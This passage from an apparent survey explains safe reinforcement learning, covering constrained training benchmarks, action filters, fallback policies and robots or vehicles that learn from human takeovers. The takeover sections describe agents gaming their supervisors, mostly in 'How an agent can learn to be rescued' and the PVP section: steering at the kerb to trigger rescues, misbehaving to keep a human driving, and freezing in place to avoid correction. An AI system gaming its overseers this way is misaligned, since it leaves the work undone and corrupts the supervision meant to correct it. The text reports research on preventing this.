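Later methods change the size of the safety step or the strength of the guarantee. To produce finished policies with zero cost, Wagner and colleagues require each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available in the trust region. The rest of the update can then be used to increase reward. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* bounds violations throughout training if the first policy is safe. If it is unsafe, violations shrink towards the bound.

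The policies in that work were trained in simulation, then run on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further learning. The hardware tests therefore show how the finished policies behave, but not whether the bound would protect a robot that learns on physical hardware.

### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

Papers on constrained learning usually report the reward and cost of the finished policy, which can hide a bad record during training. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, measured both. CRAX is a set of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. They gave every method 500 million steps per run and a cost budget of 25 per episode, and repeated each run ten times. For four methods on the easiest level, they also calculated the average excess over the budget during training:

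$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt$$

Here Ĉ(t) is the average cost of an episode after t steps, and T_0 and T_1 are the start and end of the measured training. A value of 0 means the average cost never exceeded the budget. A value of 1 means the excess, averaged over training, equaled the budget.

All four methods are on-policy. Two are Lagrangian versions of a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). One uses the ordinary weight and the other uses the PID weight. FOCOPS is a trust-region method. P3O applies a cost penalty with a fixed multiplier while the agent is over budget.

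P3O learned fastest on average. Tomilin and colleagues measured speed by the area under the reward curve, relative to the best final reward on the task. P3O scored 0.59, against 0.51 for the ordinary Lagrangian method and 0.48 for the PID version. P3O also had the highest violation score on every task where the budget made a difference, except one in which a robot runs in circles. Its penalty may explain part of this. The penalty starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% at a time, so it needs 49 increases to reach 1, and in the meantime it does little to deter the agent from danger.

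The clearest gap between training and result came from Humanoid Velocity, where a simulated humanoid should run forward without exceeding a speed limit.

| Method | Final reward | Final cost (budget 25) | Over budget during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 5,376 | 1,153 | Yes, and still at the end |
| PPO with ordinary Lagrangian weight | 2,443 | 12.0 | Yes |
| PPO with PID weight | 2,416 | 14.3 | Yes, but by less |
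| P3O | 1,626 | 19.3 | Yes, on average by more than the whole budget |
| FOCOPS | 228 | 3.1 | No |

All four constrained methods look safe by their final costs, but three of them exceeded the limit during training. FOCOPS stayed within it but barely learned to run. P3O exceeded the budget by an average of more than 25 units per episode. An episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps contain at least 250,000 episodes, and P3O's total excess was over 6 million units of cost. The budget was already generous, at 12.5 units per 1,000 steps.

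The PID version had a lower violation score than the ordinary Lagrangian method on every task where either one exceeded the budget. Tomilin and colleagues set its proportional gain to 10 and its other two gains to 0.01, so the derivative term, which responds to rising costs before a breach, contributed very little. Most of the improvement probably came from the penalty weight rising and falling faster once a breach had begun.

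Results also depended heavily on the task. When a robot had to push a block past hazards or run in circles inside a boundary, every method clearly exceeded the budget, because the agent first had to discover what was unsafe. On two walking tasks no method ever exceeded it, but neither did the final policy from PPO, which ignored safety, so staying within the budget there shows only that it was loose. When Tomilin and colleagues cut the budget from 25 to 15, the ordinary Lagrangian method lost much more reward than it gained when they raised the budget to 35 instead.

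None of these runs would be practical on a physical robot. The simulated humanoid makes a decision every 0.015 seconds, so 500 million steps would take about 87 days of continuous running.

### Filtering actions before execution

An action filter can protect the machine while the policy is still bad. The simplest kind is a shield, which masks actions that engineers or software have identified as unsafe in advance. This suits machines with a few discrete moves. For continuous controls such as steering, a safety layer projects the agent's action onto the permitted set, which means that it sends the closest permitted action:

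$$a_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \lVert a - a_{\text{agent}} \rVert^2$$

If the agent steers 10 degrees left and the permitted range ends at 8 degrees left, the car steers 8 degrees left.

The difficult part is working out the permitted set A_safe. One common tool is a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

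$$\dot h(s,a) \ge -\kappa\, h(s)$$

for some positive constant κ. Suppose h is the distance between a robot's hand and a wall, and κ is 2 per second. At 0.4 metres the hand may approach at up to 0.8 metres per second, at 0.1 metres only at 0.2, and at the wall not at all. The hand slows down well before contact, and the agent stays free to move as it likes elsewhere.

To check this condition, the filter has to predict how each action will change h, which usually requires a model of the robot's dynamics. Ma and colleagues see this requirement as the main obstacle to using such filters on complex tasks. If the model underestimates how far the hand will slide, the filter will permit a collision.

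Oh and colleagues tested how much the accuracy of the filter matters. They combined soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, with two filters on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. One filter simulated what would happen after a proposed action before accepting it. With this filter, the agent had no violations during training, and its final return matched or exceeded those of CPO and unfiltered SAC. The other filter relied on a learned estimate of danger. With it, the agent still had some violations, but far fewer than without a filter.

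So a good filter need not slow learning or worsen the agent's final performance, but a filter that restricts harmless actions can. According to *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), constraints often slow learning and can worsen final performance. The paper proposes a filter that distinguishes actions that approach the boundary of the safe region from those that move away, and intervenes only when necessary. For example, a robot next to a wall can back away at any speed.

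### How little a filter needs to know

A full model of the dynamics is not always necessary. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, asked how much information a controller needs to rule out violations from the start. They considered machines that follow

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$$

where x is the state, u is the control action, f describes how the machine moves by itself, and g describes the effect of the controls. They proved that if f is completely unknown, no controller can guarantee safety from a single snapshot of the state. However, any stretch of recent history, however short, is enough if the controller also has a formula for the safe region, the direction in which each control pushes, and rough limits on how hard it pushes.

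A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose a vehicle is drifting towards the edge of a road at 2 metres per second with the control at zero. The controller has no model of the drift, which might come from wind or a slope, but it can measure the drift from the last two positions. To make the vehicle move away from the edge at 0.5 metres per second, it must change the speed by 2.5 metres per second. If one unit of control changes the speed by between 1 and 3 metres per second, 2.5 units will always be enough, and the vehicle will move away at between 0.5 and 5.5 metres per second. The correction may be rougher than necessary, but it is safe without any knowledge of f.

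While the vehicle is far from the edge, the correcting controller leaves the agent's actions unchanged. Ray and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle with four state variables, using REINFORCE, one of the simplest policy-learning algorithms. On its own, REINFORCE spent part of each training run in unsafe states. CPO reduced that share but did not eliminate it. With the controller, REINFORCE spent no time in unsafe states and learned the task about as fast as CPO or REINFORCE alone.

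The proof assumes that the controls can directly change every component of the state, but a car's pedals change its position only through its speed. It also assumes continuous control with no gap between measurements. Real actuators also have limits, so a large correction may be impossible. In that case, Ray and colleagues suggest a wider safety margin, which gives the controller more time to correct the motion with smaller actions.

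### A safe policy to fall back on

Software can also hand the controls to a policy that is already safe, instead of calculating a correction at each step. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such a policy is available, perhaps from a simulator or old recordings. Before each action, the system adds the safety penalties so far in the run to a pessimistic forecast of those still to come if the agent takes this action and the cautious policy then controls the rest of the run. If the total reaches the allowed limit, the cautious policy takes over.

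With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an agent that has used 10 may act if it is forecast to use 12 more, for a total of 22. It may not act if the forecast is 16, because the total would be 26. The forecast comes from a learned model of the environment and adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. The agent therefore has little freedom in unfamiliar places at first, and gains more as the model improves.

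The agent practises risky behaviour inside the model. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of what that policy would have earned. This encourages the agent to learn behaviour that never triggers the cautious policy, unless that policy would do better anyway. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues penalised corrections in their drone experiments for a similar purpose.

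Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every training episode, and they also bound the regret. The proof requires a safe fallback policy and a model with reliable error estimates. In benchmark tests, their method beat other safe exploration methods on both safety and performance, and they also report safe learning on real hardware. Because the guarantee limits only expected cost, it does not rule out accidents when the budget is above zero.

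In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022) train a fallback policy in a controlled environment where violations do no harm. This "guide" is rewarded for covering distance within a safety limit rather than for completing a task, so it learns to explore widely and safely. The guide collects the first data on the real task. A "student" policy then learns the task, imitating the guide closely while its own behaviour exceeds the safety limit and less as it becomes safe. In their experiments, this prevented nearly all violations on the new task, and the student learned faster than students with a simpler guide. The approach also let them keep using a Lagrangian method, which they note may be unsafe until the end of training when used alone.

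### Learned safety critics on real robots

For many tasks nobody has a dynamics model or a formula for the safe region. A robot that pushes a USB plug into a socket can damage either one with a small excess of force at a bad angle. In such cases engineers can train a safety critic, a network that estimates the risk of a future violation. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, define the risk as

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big]$$

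where c is 1 if a violation happens now and 0 otherwise, and s' and a' are the next state and action. With a discount γ_risk of 0.9, a certain violation five steps away gives a risk of about 0.59, and one twenty steps away gives about 0.12. The threshold at which the critic triggers an override therefore determines how early the override comes.

Like HIRL's Blocker, a safety critic can fail in situations unlike its training examples. SEVI's critic therefore also estimates how much evidence supports each prediction. If the risk is high or the evidence is weak, a recovery policy takes over and moves the robot to a safer position. People provide this policy's training data by steering the robot out of near-failures by remote control. Shithil and Liu do not let the policy learn by trial and error, because experiments near failure are the most likely to break something.

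Shithil and Liu tested the system on two simulated tasks and on USB insertion with a real Franka arm. It had the fewest unsafe events of all the methods they compared, and 13.4% to 57.1% fewer than earlier reinforcement learning with a recovery policy. They do not guarantee zero violations, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from a limited set of recordings.

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also uses a recovery policy while a robot arm improves on a policy from earlier training. It decides when to switch by using a learned world model to predict the cost of the next few steps. Looking ahead can reveal dangers that build up slowly, as it did with Xu and colleagues' sluggish puck. However, Shithil and Liu warn that a world model trained on few failures can classify unsafe actions as safe in unfamiliar situations.

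The methods differ mainly in what people must provide before training begins.

| Safeguard | What people must supply beforehand | When it can act |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian weight | A cost signal and a budget | Mostly after a breach |
| CPO | A cost signal, a budget and preferably a safe first policy | Before a policy update |
| Shield | The forbidden actions, or a model from which to compute them | Before each action |
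| Projection with a barrier function | A formula for the safe region and usually a dynamics model | Before each action |
| Ray and colleagues' controller | A formula for the safe region and the direction and rough strength of each control | Before each action |
| Fallback policy | A policy that is already safe and a model with reliable error estimates | Before each action |
| Safety critic with recovery policy | Recorded failures and demonstrations of recovery | Before each action, if the critic detects the danger |

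A filter can also be useful after training with a constrained objective. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a policy from a safe learning method on a real Unitree H1 humanoid. The robot broke limits on joint position, speed, torque or collisions 10.04 times per second. A barrier-function filter, which uses a model of the robot, reduced the rate to 0.80 per second, and on a real Kinova arm it eliminated violations. The policies had finished learning, so these results are not evidence about safety during training. They do show that a robot can still break limits often when its policy was trained with a safety budget in the objective, and that adding a filter does not always prevent every violation.

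### When nobody can write the cost function

All these methods assume that somebody can define in code what is unsafe. That is easy for a speed limit but hard for an aggressive lane change, where the answer depends on the other cars and the observer's judgment. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024), Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri get the cost function from an evaluator's labels. Between rounds of training, the evaluator watches a recorded run, which the software divides into segments, and marks each segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it and safe otherwise.

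The software then has to work out which moment was to blame. It gives every step in a segment the segment's label and trains a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, the estimated probability that a given action is safe in a given state approaches

$$\frac{G}{G + B}$$

where G is how often that pair of state and action appears in safe segments and B is how often it appears in unsafe ones. A pair with a probability below one half receives a cost of 1. Something truly unsafe appears only in unsafe segments, so its probability is 0. A harmless action that appears 60 times in safe segments and 100 times in unsafe ones gets 60/160, or 0.375, and wrongly receives a cost as well. With enough feedback the errors all go in this direction, so a policy that meets the budget under the learned cost also meets it under the true one, but it may be too cautious.

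Shorter segments reduce the error and increase the work. The software limits the work by showing the evaluator only runs that contain enough unfamiliar states. The averages per training run for some of the tasks were:

| Task | Runs shown | Labels per run | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot with a forbidden area | 647 | 1 | 647 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 4,170 | 1 | 4,170 |
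| Car changing lanes | 3,511 | 100 | about 351,000 |
| Car on a blocked road | 6,242 | 100 | about 624,000 |
| Wheeled robot among small obstacles | 7,892 | 1,000 | about 7.9 million |

For the last three tasks, the evaluator had to label every step. The wheeled robot touches its small obstacles so briefly that a single label for a whole run gives almost no information about where the danger was. At a tenth of a second per label, which Saunders and colleagues took as a minimum, labelling would take about 17 hours for the blocked road and about 219 hours for the wheeled robot. A person could save time by marking whole stretches at once, but nobody tested this. The labels came from a script with access to the true cost function, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real people would give noisier answers.

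With these labels, the agent earned at least 80% of the reward of the best Lagrangian agent with the true cost function in 7 of 11 benchmark tasks. In the driving tasks, it was about as safe as the Lagrangian agent. Chirra and colleagues also used the cost function learned with a simple rolling robot to train a four-legged one without any new labels. On a task with a boundary, the four-legged robot broke the limit in 1.8 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 6.3 when it trained with the true cost. Its reward was about a quarter lower with the learned cost, as one would expect from a conservative cost function.

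The evaluator gives all this feedback after the agent has acted, so it can record violations but not prevent them. In the driving tasks, the untrained policy was so unsafe that any long segment would have contained a violation. The timing also affects which errors in the learned cost get corrected. If the cost is too high for a harmless manoeuvre, the policy avoids it and never collects the feedback that would correct the error. A cost that is too low for a dangerous manoeuvre does get corrected, but only after the policy tries the manoeuvre and the evaluator marks it as unsafe. On a real road, each such correction would follow a real violation.

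## How does a vehicle learn from a supervisor who takes the controls?

When a supervisor can take the controls at any moment, the vehicle follows a mixture of two policies during training. Li and colleagues, who built a method called Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), write the mixture as

$$\pi_b(a \mid s) = \pi_n(a \mid s)\,\big(1 - I(s,a)\big) + \pi_h(a \mid s)\,G(s)$$

where π_n is the agent's policy and π_h is the human's. I is 1 for actions the human would override, and G(s) is the probability that the agent proposes such an action. If the agent would do something unacceptable 30% of the time on a certain bend, the human drives 30% of the time there. As the agent improves, G falls and the human drives less.

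### What a takeover records

An expert who drives the whole route seldom gets close to the kerb, so an hour of expert driving contains few examples of how to steer away from it. When the agent and the human share control, the agent's mistakes bring the car close to the kerb and the human shows how to recover. Each takeover records the action the human rejected, the action the human chose in the same state, and the steps that followed.

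Li and colleagues tested the alternative, learning from recorded driving, in a simulator called MetaDrive. The simulator generates road layouts with traffic, cones and warning triangles, so researchers can test an agent on roads it has never seen. They recorded about an hour of expert driving, some 36,000 steps, and the expert reached the destination in 98% of the drives. An agent trained to copy the recorded actions, a method called behaviour cloning, reached it in 1% of test drives because small copying errors carried the car into situations the recording didn't cover.

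More data can help a lot. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to copy 250,000 steps of driving by a trained program, and it reached 57% success on new roads. Their own agent, which learned from takeovers, still did better, at 85%.

The idea is older than the driving work. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, trained a drone to fly between obstacles while an expert held a remote control with an override switch. They subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward at every step the expert controlled, and trained the policy to minimise

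$$-\sum_{\text{agent's steps}} \Psi_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{\text{expert's steps}} \lVert \mu(s_t) - a_t^{\text{expert}} \rVert^2$$

Ψ_t measures how well things went after the action, μ(s) is the action at the centre of the policy's distribution, and α sets the balance between the two sums. The first sum trains the agent to avoid situations that lead to an override, and the second trains it to copy the expert when it is in one. Wang and colleagues report that the policy learned to avoid collisions almost perfectly, although it had never experienced a collision.

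### How an agent can learn to be rescued

When an agent and a human share control, the agent can learn to provoke takeovers, and every method in this family has to prevent that. Suppose the agent steers towards the kerb, and the human takes over and drives well for the next ten seconds. The value of an action includes the rewards that come after it, so steering towards the kerb gets credit for the human's driving. If a stretch of road earns 6 units of reward when the agent drives and 10 when the human does, provoking a takeover looks about 4 units better than driving properly.

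The training record can look excellent despite this problem because the human keeps the car on the road, but the problem appears when the human leaves. Two research teams removed the part of their method that discouraged interventions, and both agents drove straight at the edge of the road during tests and never reached their destinations. Peng and colleagues ran their experiment five times with a program as supervisor, while Li and colleagues ran theirs once with a person.

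### EGPO and a budget for interventions

The supervisor in Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the 2021 method from Peng and colleagues, is a driving program that they had trained beforehand at great length. It takes over when it would itself have been very unlikely to choose the agent's action:

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{agent}} & \text{if } E(a_{\text{agent}} \mid s) \ge \eta \\ a_{\text{expert}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

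where E is the expert's policy and η is a threshold. This rule worked better than an obvious alternative, which was to intervene whenever the car got too close to another vehicle or the road's edge. With the distance rule, test success fell from 85% to 57%, probably because a short list of distances doesn't cover every kind of danger.

The agent learns its Q values by minimising

$$\beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, a_{\text{agent}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s, a_{\text{expert}})\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

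The first part applies only to steps from takeovers, where it lowers the value of the agent's choices and raises the value of the expert's. It comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from recorded data, where an agent can easily overestimate the value of actions that don't appear in the data. The second part is ordinary off-policy learning, and its target y is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

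To close the loophole, Peng and colleagues counted each step under the expert's control against a limit for the episode. They enforced the limit with a PID Lagrangian weight. The weight had to react quickly, and success dropped to 67% with the ordinary Lagrangian weight.

After about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, the agent succeeded on 85% of new roads, compared with 86% for its supervisor and 65% for an agent trained with the off-policy algorithm SAC and a Lagrangian penalty for crashes. Agents did worse when the supervising program reached its own destination only 60% or 30% of the time. The supervisor also has to leave the agent some freedom. Raising η above 0.05 reduced success, and at the extreme the supervisor drives all the time, so the weight on interventions grows until it damages training.

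In a small trial on a single map, a person, rather than the program, supervised the agent. The agent reached 90% success after 15,000 steps, while the SAC agent with a Lagrangian penalty needed 185,000 steps to reach 94%. In one version of the main experiment, Peng and colleagues set the reward to zero so that the agent learned only from the supervisor. It still succeeded 79% of the time, so it learned most of what it needed from the takeovers.

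### HACO and the price of the first step

HACO drops the reward altogether, so nobody has to write a formula for good driving. The agent instead learns a "proxy value", a substitute for Q that it gets from the human's choices. Li and colleagues train it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y - Q(s,\hat a)\big)^2 + I(s,a_n)\,\big(Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)\big)\Big]$$

where â is the action the car carried out, a_n is the agent's proposal and a_h is the human's action. The target y contains the discounted value of the next state and a bonus for keeping the policy varied, but no reward. The second term makes the human's action more valuable than the one it replaced.

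A separate network, Q_int, predicts the total charge for future interventions. The agent then chooses its policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a_n) - \alpha \log \pi_n(a_n \mid s) - Q_{\text{int}}(s,a_n)\big]$$

The middle term is the bonus for variety, which keeps the agent exploring the actions that the human allows.

The details of the charge turned out to matter a great deal. When the human takes over, the agent pays

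$$C = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n \rVert\,\lVert a_h \rVert}$$

which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two actions. Each action is a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the agent wants full throttle and the human brakes hard, with the wheel straight in both cases, the actions point in opposite directions and the charge is 2. If both accelerate equally but one steers left and the other right by the same amount as they accelerate, the charge is 1. If they agree, it is 0.

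The agent receives a penalty only at the first step of a takeover, because only the action it proposed at that step triggered the takeover. The agent keeps proposing actions while the human drives, but they have no effect on the car. Penalising all of them would make the total penalty depend on how long the human chose to drive.

Li and colleagues scale the penalty for an intervention by how much the human's action differs from the agent's, because people react late. Suppose the agent swerves towards a cone and starts to correct itself. Half a second after the swerve, the human grabs the wheel and steers the same way as the agent. A fixed penalty would punish the agent for the correction, but the cosine penalty is close to zero because the two actions nearly agree. In the one run with a fixed penalty of 1, the agent learned to avoid being corrected by never moving from its starting point.

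However, the cosine ignores the size of an action, so an agent that brakes weakly when the human makes an emergency stop receives no penalty, as long as neither of them steers. In the late-reaction example, the original swerve is not penalized either. HACO therefore misses some mistakes in exchange for fewer undeserved penalties.

With these choices, agents reached their destination in an average of 83% of test drives across three runs, after 30,000 training steps. A person supplied the action in 8,316 of those steps, and training took about 50 minutes. Without a supervisor, SAC with a penalty for crashes needed a million steps to reach 82% and crashed thousands of times during training. In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO needed 8,000 steps to match an unsupervised agent trained for 500,000, but both succeeded in only 35% of drives in a new town.

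The supervisor's habits also affected the outcome. When the supervisor intervened rarely and then drove for a long stretch, success fell to 40% in a single run. The agent receives one penalty per takeover, so long, infrequent takeovers give it fewer signals about which actions to avoid.

### Proxy Value Propagation

HACO's loss contains the difference between two values, and nothing in that term limits how large the difference can grow. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, fix the values directly. Their method, PVP, dates from 2023. It labels the human's action +1 and the overridden action −1, and trains the Q network to match:

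$$J_{\text{PV}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h) - 1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n) + 1\big)^2\Big]$$

This covers only the steps in which the human was driving. To reach the other steps, PVP uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts the value of each action to fit the value of the state it leads to:

$$J_{\text{TD}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big]$$

The network minimises the sum of the two. There is no reward in either.

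Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and is heading for a traffic cone. At step 100, the agent proposes driving straight ahead. The human presses the takeover button, steers around the cone and lets go two seconds later, at step 120. The software stores these 20 steps in a human buffer, each with the state, the human's action, the agent's rejected proposal and the next state. It stores the agent's steps from before and after the takeover in a separate buffer.

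If the network starts with a value of 0 for both actions at step 100, the labelling loss is 1 + 1 = 2. Training moves the value of the human's steering towards +1 and the value of "straight on" towards −1, and the policy shifts towards the human's steering because it has the higher value.

The agent was driving at step 99, and nobody labelled its action, so the value of that action is calculated from step 100. Because steering is continuous, the software can't compare every possible action at step 100, so it uses the one the current policy would choose. At first the policy would still drive straight on, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the target for step 99 is 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99, which discourages the agent from approaching the cone. Once the policy has learned to steer around the cone, the target becomes 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and approaching it is no longer discouraged. Repeating the calculation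 for earlier steps gives a value of about 0.90 ten steps before the takeover and 0.37 a hundred steps before.

When Peng and colleagues removed temporal-difference (TD) learning, the test success rate fell from 86% to 22%. With labels alone, the agent learns what to do only in the places where a human took over, which are a small part of any road.

If the agent and the human choose the same action, the two labels cancel out, and the loss is smallest at a value of 0. The agent's correct proposal therefore gets a neutral value instead of a penalty, so PVP handles late reactions without a separate rule.

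Replacing PVP's value labels with rewards gives the agent a reason to keep the human driving. The agent would get +1 for the human's actions and −1 for its own overridden ones, but the −1 is unusable because TD learning needs to know the state that followed, and the car never carried out the overridden action. Only the +1 for each step the human drives remains. Over a 100-step takeover, these rewards would add up to about 63 at a discount of 0.99, whereas a PVP label sets the value at 1 no matter how long the human drives. When Peng and colleagues tried the reward version, the agent constantly misbehaved to keep the human driving and learned nothing from the human's help.

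PVP also draws half of each training batch from the human buffer and half from the agent's. Takeovers become rare as the agent improves, so with uniform sampling the agent's own steps would far outnumber the human's. Some agents forgot how to pull away from a standstill, although the human had shown them several times, because pulling away takes only a moment and leaves few steps in the buffer. Without the equal split, the success rate in CARLA fell from 73% to 33%, apparently in a single run. Lipton and colleagues countered the same kind of forgetting with a separate store of dangerous states.

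PVP also removes random variation from the agent's actions. Supervisors found a jittery car tiring to watch and hard to correct. A version of PVP that kept this variation succeeded only 20% of the time in CARLA.

People using a keyboard trained PVP agents to 86% success on new MetaDrive roads in 40,000 steps, 14,600 of which they drove themselves. With a gamepad, success was 92% and people drove only 7,400 steps. HACO did much worse than its published result with every device in these tests, and it never succeeded with the gamepad. Peng and colleagues attribute this to people pushing the stick as far as it goes. HACO's values are unbounded, so they reinforce extreme actions more and more, whereas PVP's values stop at 1. Peng and colleagues report the best version of each agent saved during training, so the scores are somewhat higher than a user should expect from the final version.

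### From simulator to campus road

Li and colleagues at Tianjin University adapted PVP for their work on a real vehicle. Their method, H-DSAC, learns a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The network outputs a mean Q and a standard deviation σ, and for a label y of +1 or −1 it minimises, apart from a factor that controls how fast σ changes,

$$\frac{(y - Q)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln \sigma$$

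A label y moves the predicted mean Q in proportion to (y − Q)/σ², where σ is the predicted standard deviation. If Q is 0 and the label is 1, this value is 4 when σ is 0.5 and 0.25 when σ is 2. Labels have less effect where the prediction is more uncertain, which should make training steadier when similar situations have led to different results.

In simulation, H-DSAC succeeded in 83% of test drives and PVP in 80%, with about the same amount of human driving. That difference is within the variation between runs. H-DSAC had a clearer advantage in crashes, with 0.31 per test drive compared with 0.65 for PVP.

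The more important result came from an unmanned ground vehicle on the university's roads, among real pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The vehicle started with an untrained policy, and a driver could override it with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. It received no reward and drove continuously under supervision for 100,000 steps, without separate episodes. At ten steps a second, that is about 2.8 hours, although Li and colleagues report about two hours.

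For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle behaved almost at random and the driver took over often. By 40,000 it could drive straight, but its speed still oscillated. Around 50,000 the researchers made the traffic more difficult, and takeovers rose sharply. They fell again by 60,000, and by about 80,000 the vehicle could finish the route unaided. In tests, it turned left around a pedestrian, stopped for another who was crossing, and drove a second route it had not trained on.

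This is good evidence that a vehicle can learn to drive from scratch on a real road in an afternoon. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because Li and colleagues describe completed routes but don't give a success rate over repeated drives. They also didn't test any other learning method on the vehicle. Training was fast partly because the agent didn't have to learn perception. The vehicle's software detected obstacles and converted them into 240 distance readings, and it supplied the position of the lane and the next 30 points on the route.

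### Mobile robots in a quarter of an hour

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged Unitree Go2. One task was to travel along a corridor without hitting boxes or people, using raw colour and depth images, which are a difficult input to learn from. The other was to follow a walking person at about 4 metres.

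Their method, PVP4Real, keeps PVP's value network and adds behaviour cloning to the policy, which now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[I(s)\,\log \pi_n(a_h \mid s)\big]$$

The second term directly rewards the policy for making the human's action likely. With PVP alone, the policy learns about that action only through the value network, which is unreliable early in training. In simulation, PVP4Real needed less expert intervention than PVP.

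Each robot trained for 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which is under seven minutes of driving. With pauses for hardware and computation, training finished within 15 minutes. The table compares the results with behaviour cloning from about 2,000 steps of human driving. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

| Task | Behaviour cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor: drive straight | 25% | 100% |
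| Corridor: avoid fixed obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor: avoid a walking person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor: emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Delivery robot: stop when the person stops | 45% | 85% |
| Four-legged robot: follow a sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

Nobody had demonstrated the sharp turn to either policy. Peng and colleagues explain that a human driver rarely loses sight of the person, so the cloned policy had no training examples of what to do when that happened. The agent trained with takeovers had lost sight of people through its own mistakes, and its training included examples of the human recovering.

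An 85% success rate means 3 failures in 20 attempts, and a failure in the corridor could be a collision. That failure rate may be acceptable for a slow delivery robot in an experiment, but not for a car. The real-world tests also lack a comparison with plain PVP, so they are better evidence for learning from takeovers in general than for the added term.

### Learning from the crash that the human prevented

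When a supervisor intervenes early, the agent never reaches the most dangerous states, so it learns little about how to act in them. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses predictions to fill this gap in the data. Once a second, the software predicts where the car will go if it keeps repeating the agent's current action, and draws the path on the screen. If the path ends in a crash, the human takes over for the next ten steps.

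The software then assumes that the human's action would also have been better than the agent's in the first few predicted states. It stores one comparison for each of these states, and trains the policy to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde s) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde s)\Big)$$

Here s̃ is a predicted state, σ is the function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If the agent's old action is ten times as likely as the human's under the policy, the loss is 0.81. It falls to 0.69 when the two are equally likely and to 0.58 when the human's is ten times as likely. The full method adds behaviour cloning on the steps the human drove. Because the policy learns from comparisons and demonstrations instead of long-run values, it cannot get credit for the human's driving.

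The assumption about predicted states becomes less accurate the further ahead it goes. A quick swerve to the left may be right for the next 0.4 seconds, but after a full second it could put the car in the oncoming lane. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the human's performance and the agent's is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}$$

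where ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how wrong the assumed preferences are, and δ_dist measures how far the stored states differ from those the agent actually visits. A longer prediction lowers δ_dist and raises δ_pref. In MetaDrive the best compromise was four steps, or 0.4 seconds.

With a real person supervising, the agent reached 76% success in 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes. The person drove for 2,900 of those steps. PVP reached 46% in the same number of steps, and the person drove for 4,900 of them. When a program took the person's place, success was 81% with the full method, 42% with behaviour cloning alone and 4% with the comparisons alone. The comparisons therefore seem to supplement demonstrations rather than replace them.

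The predictions came from the simulator, which a real car doesn't have. A simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary did nearly as well, at 78%. Cai and colleagues ran all their experiments in simulation, so nobody knows yet whether the simple model would do as well on a real road, where other traffic moves.

The MetaDrive results from human supervisors are broadly similar:

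| Method | Total steps | Steps driven by a person | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a crash penalty, unsupervised | 1,000,000 | 0 | 82% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | 83% |
| PVP, with a keyboard | 40,000 | 14,600 | 86% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 83% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | 10,000 | 2,900 | 76% |

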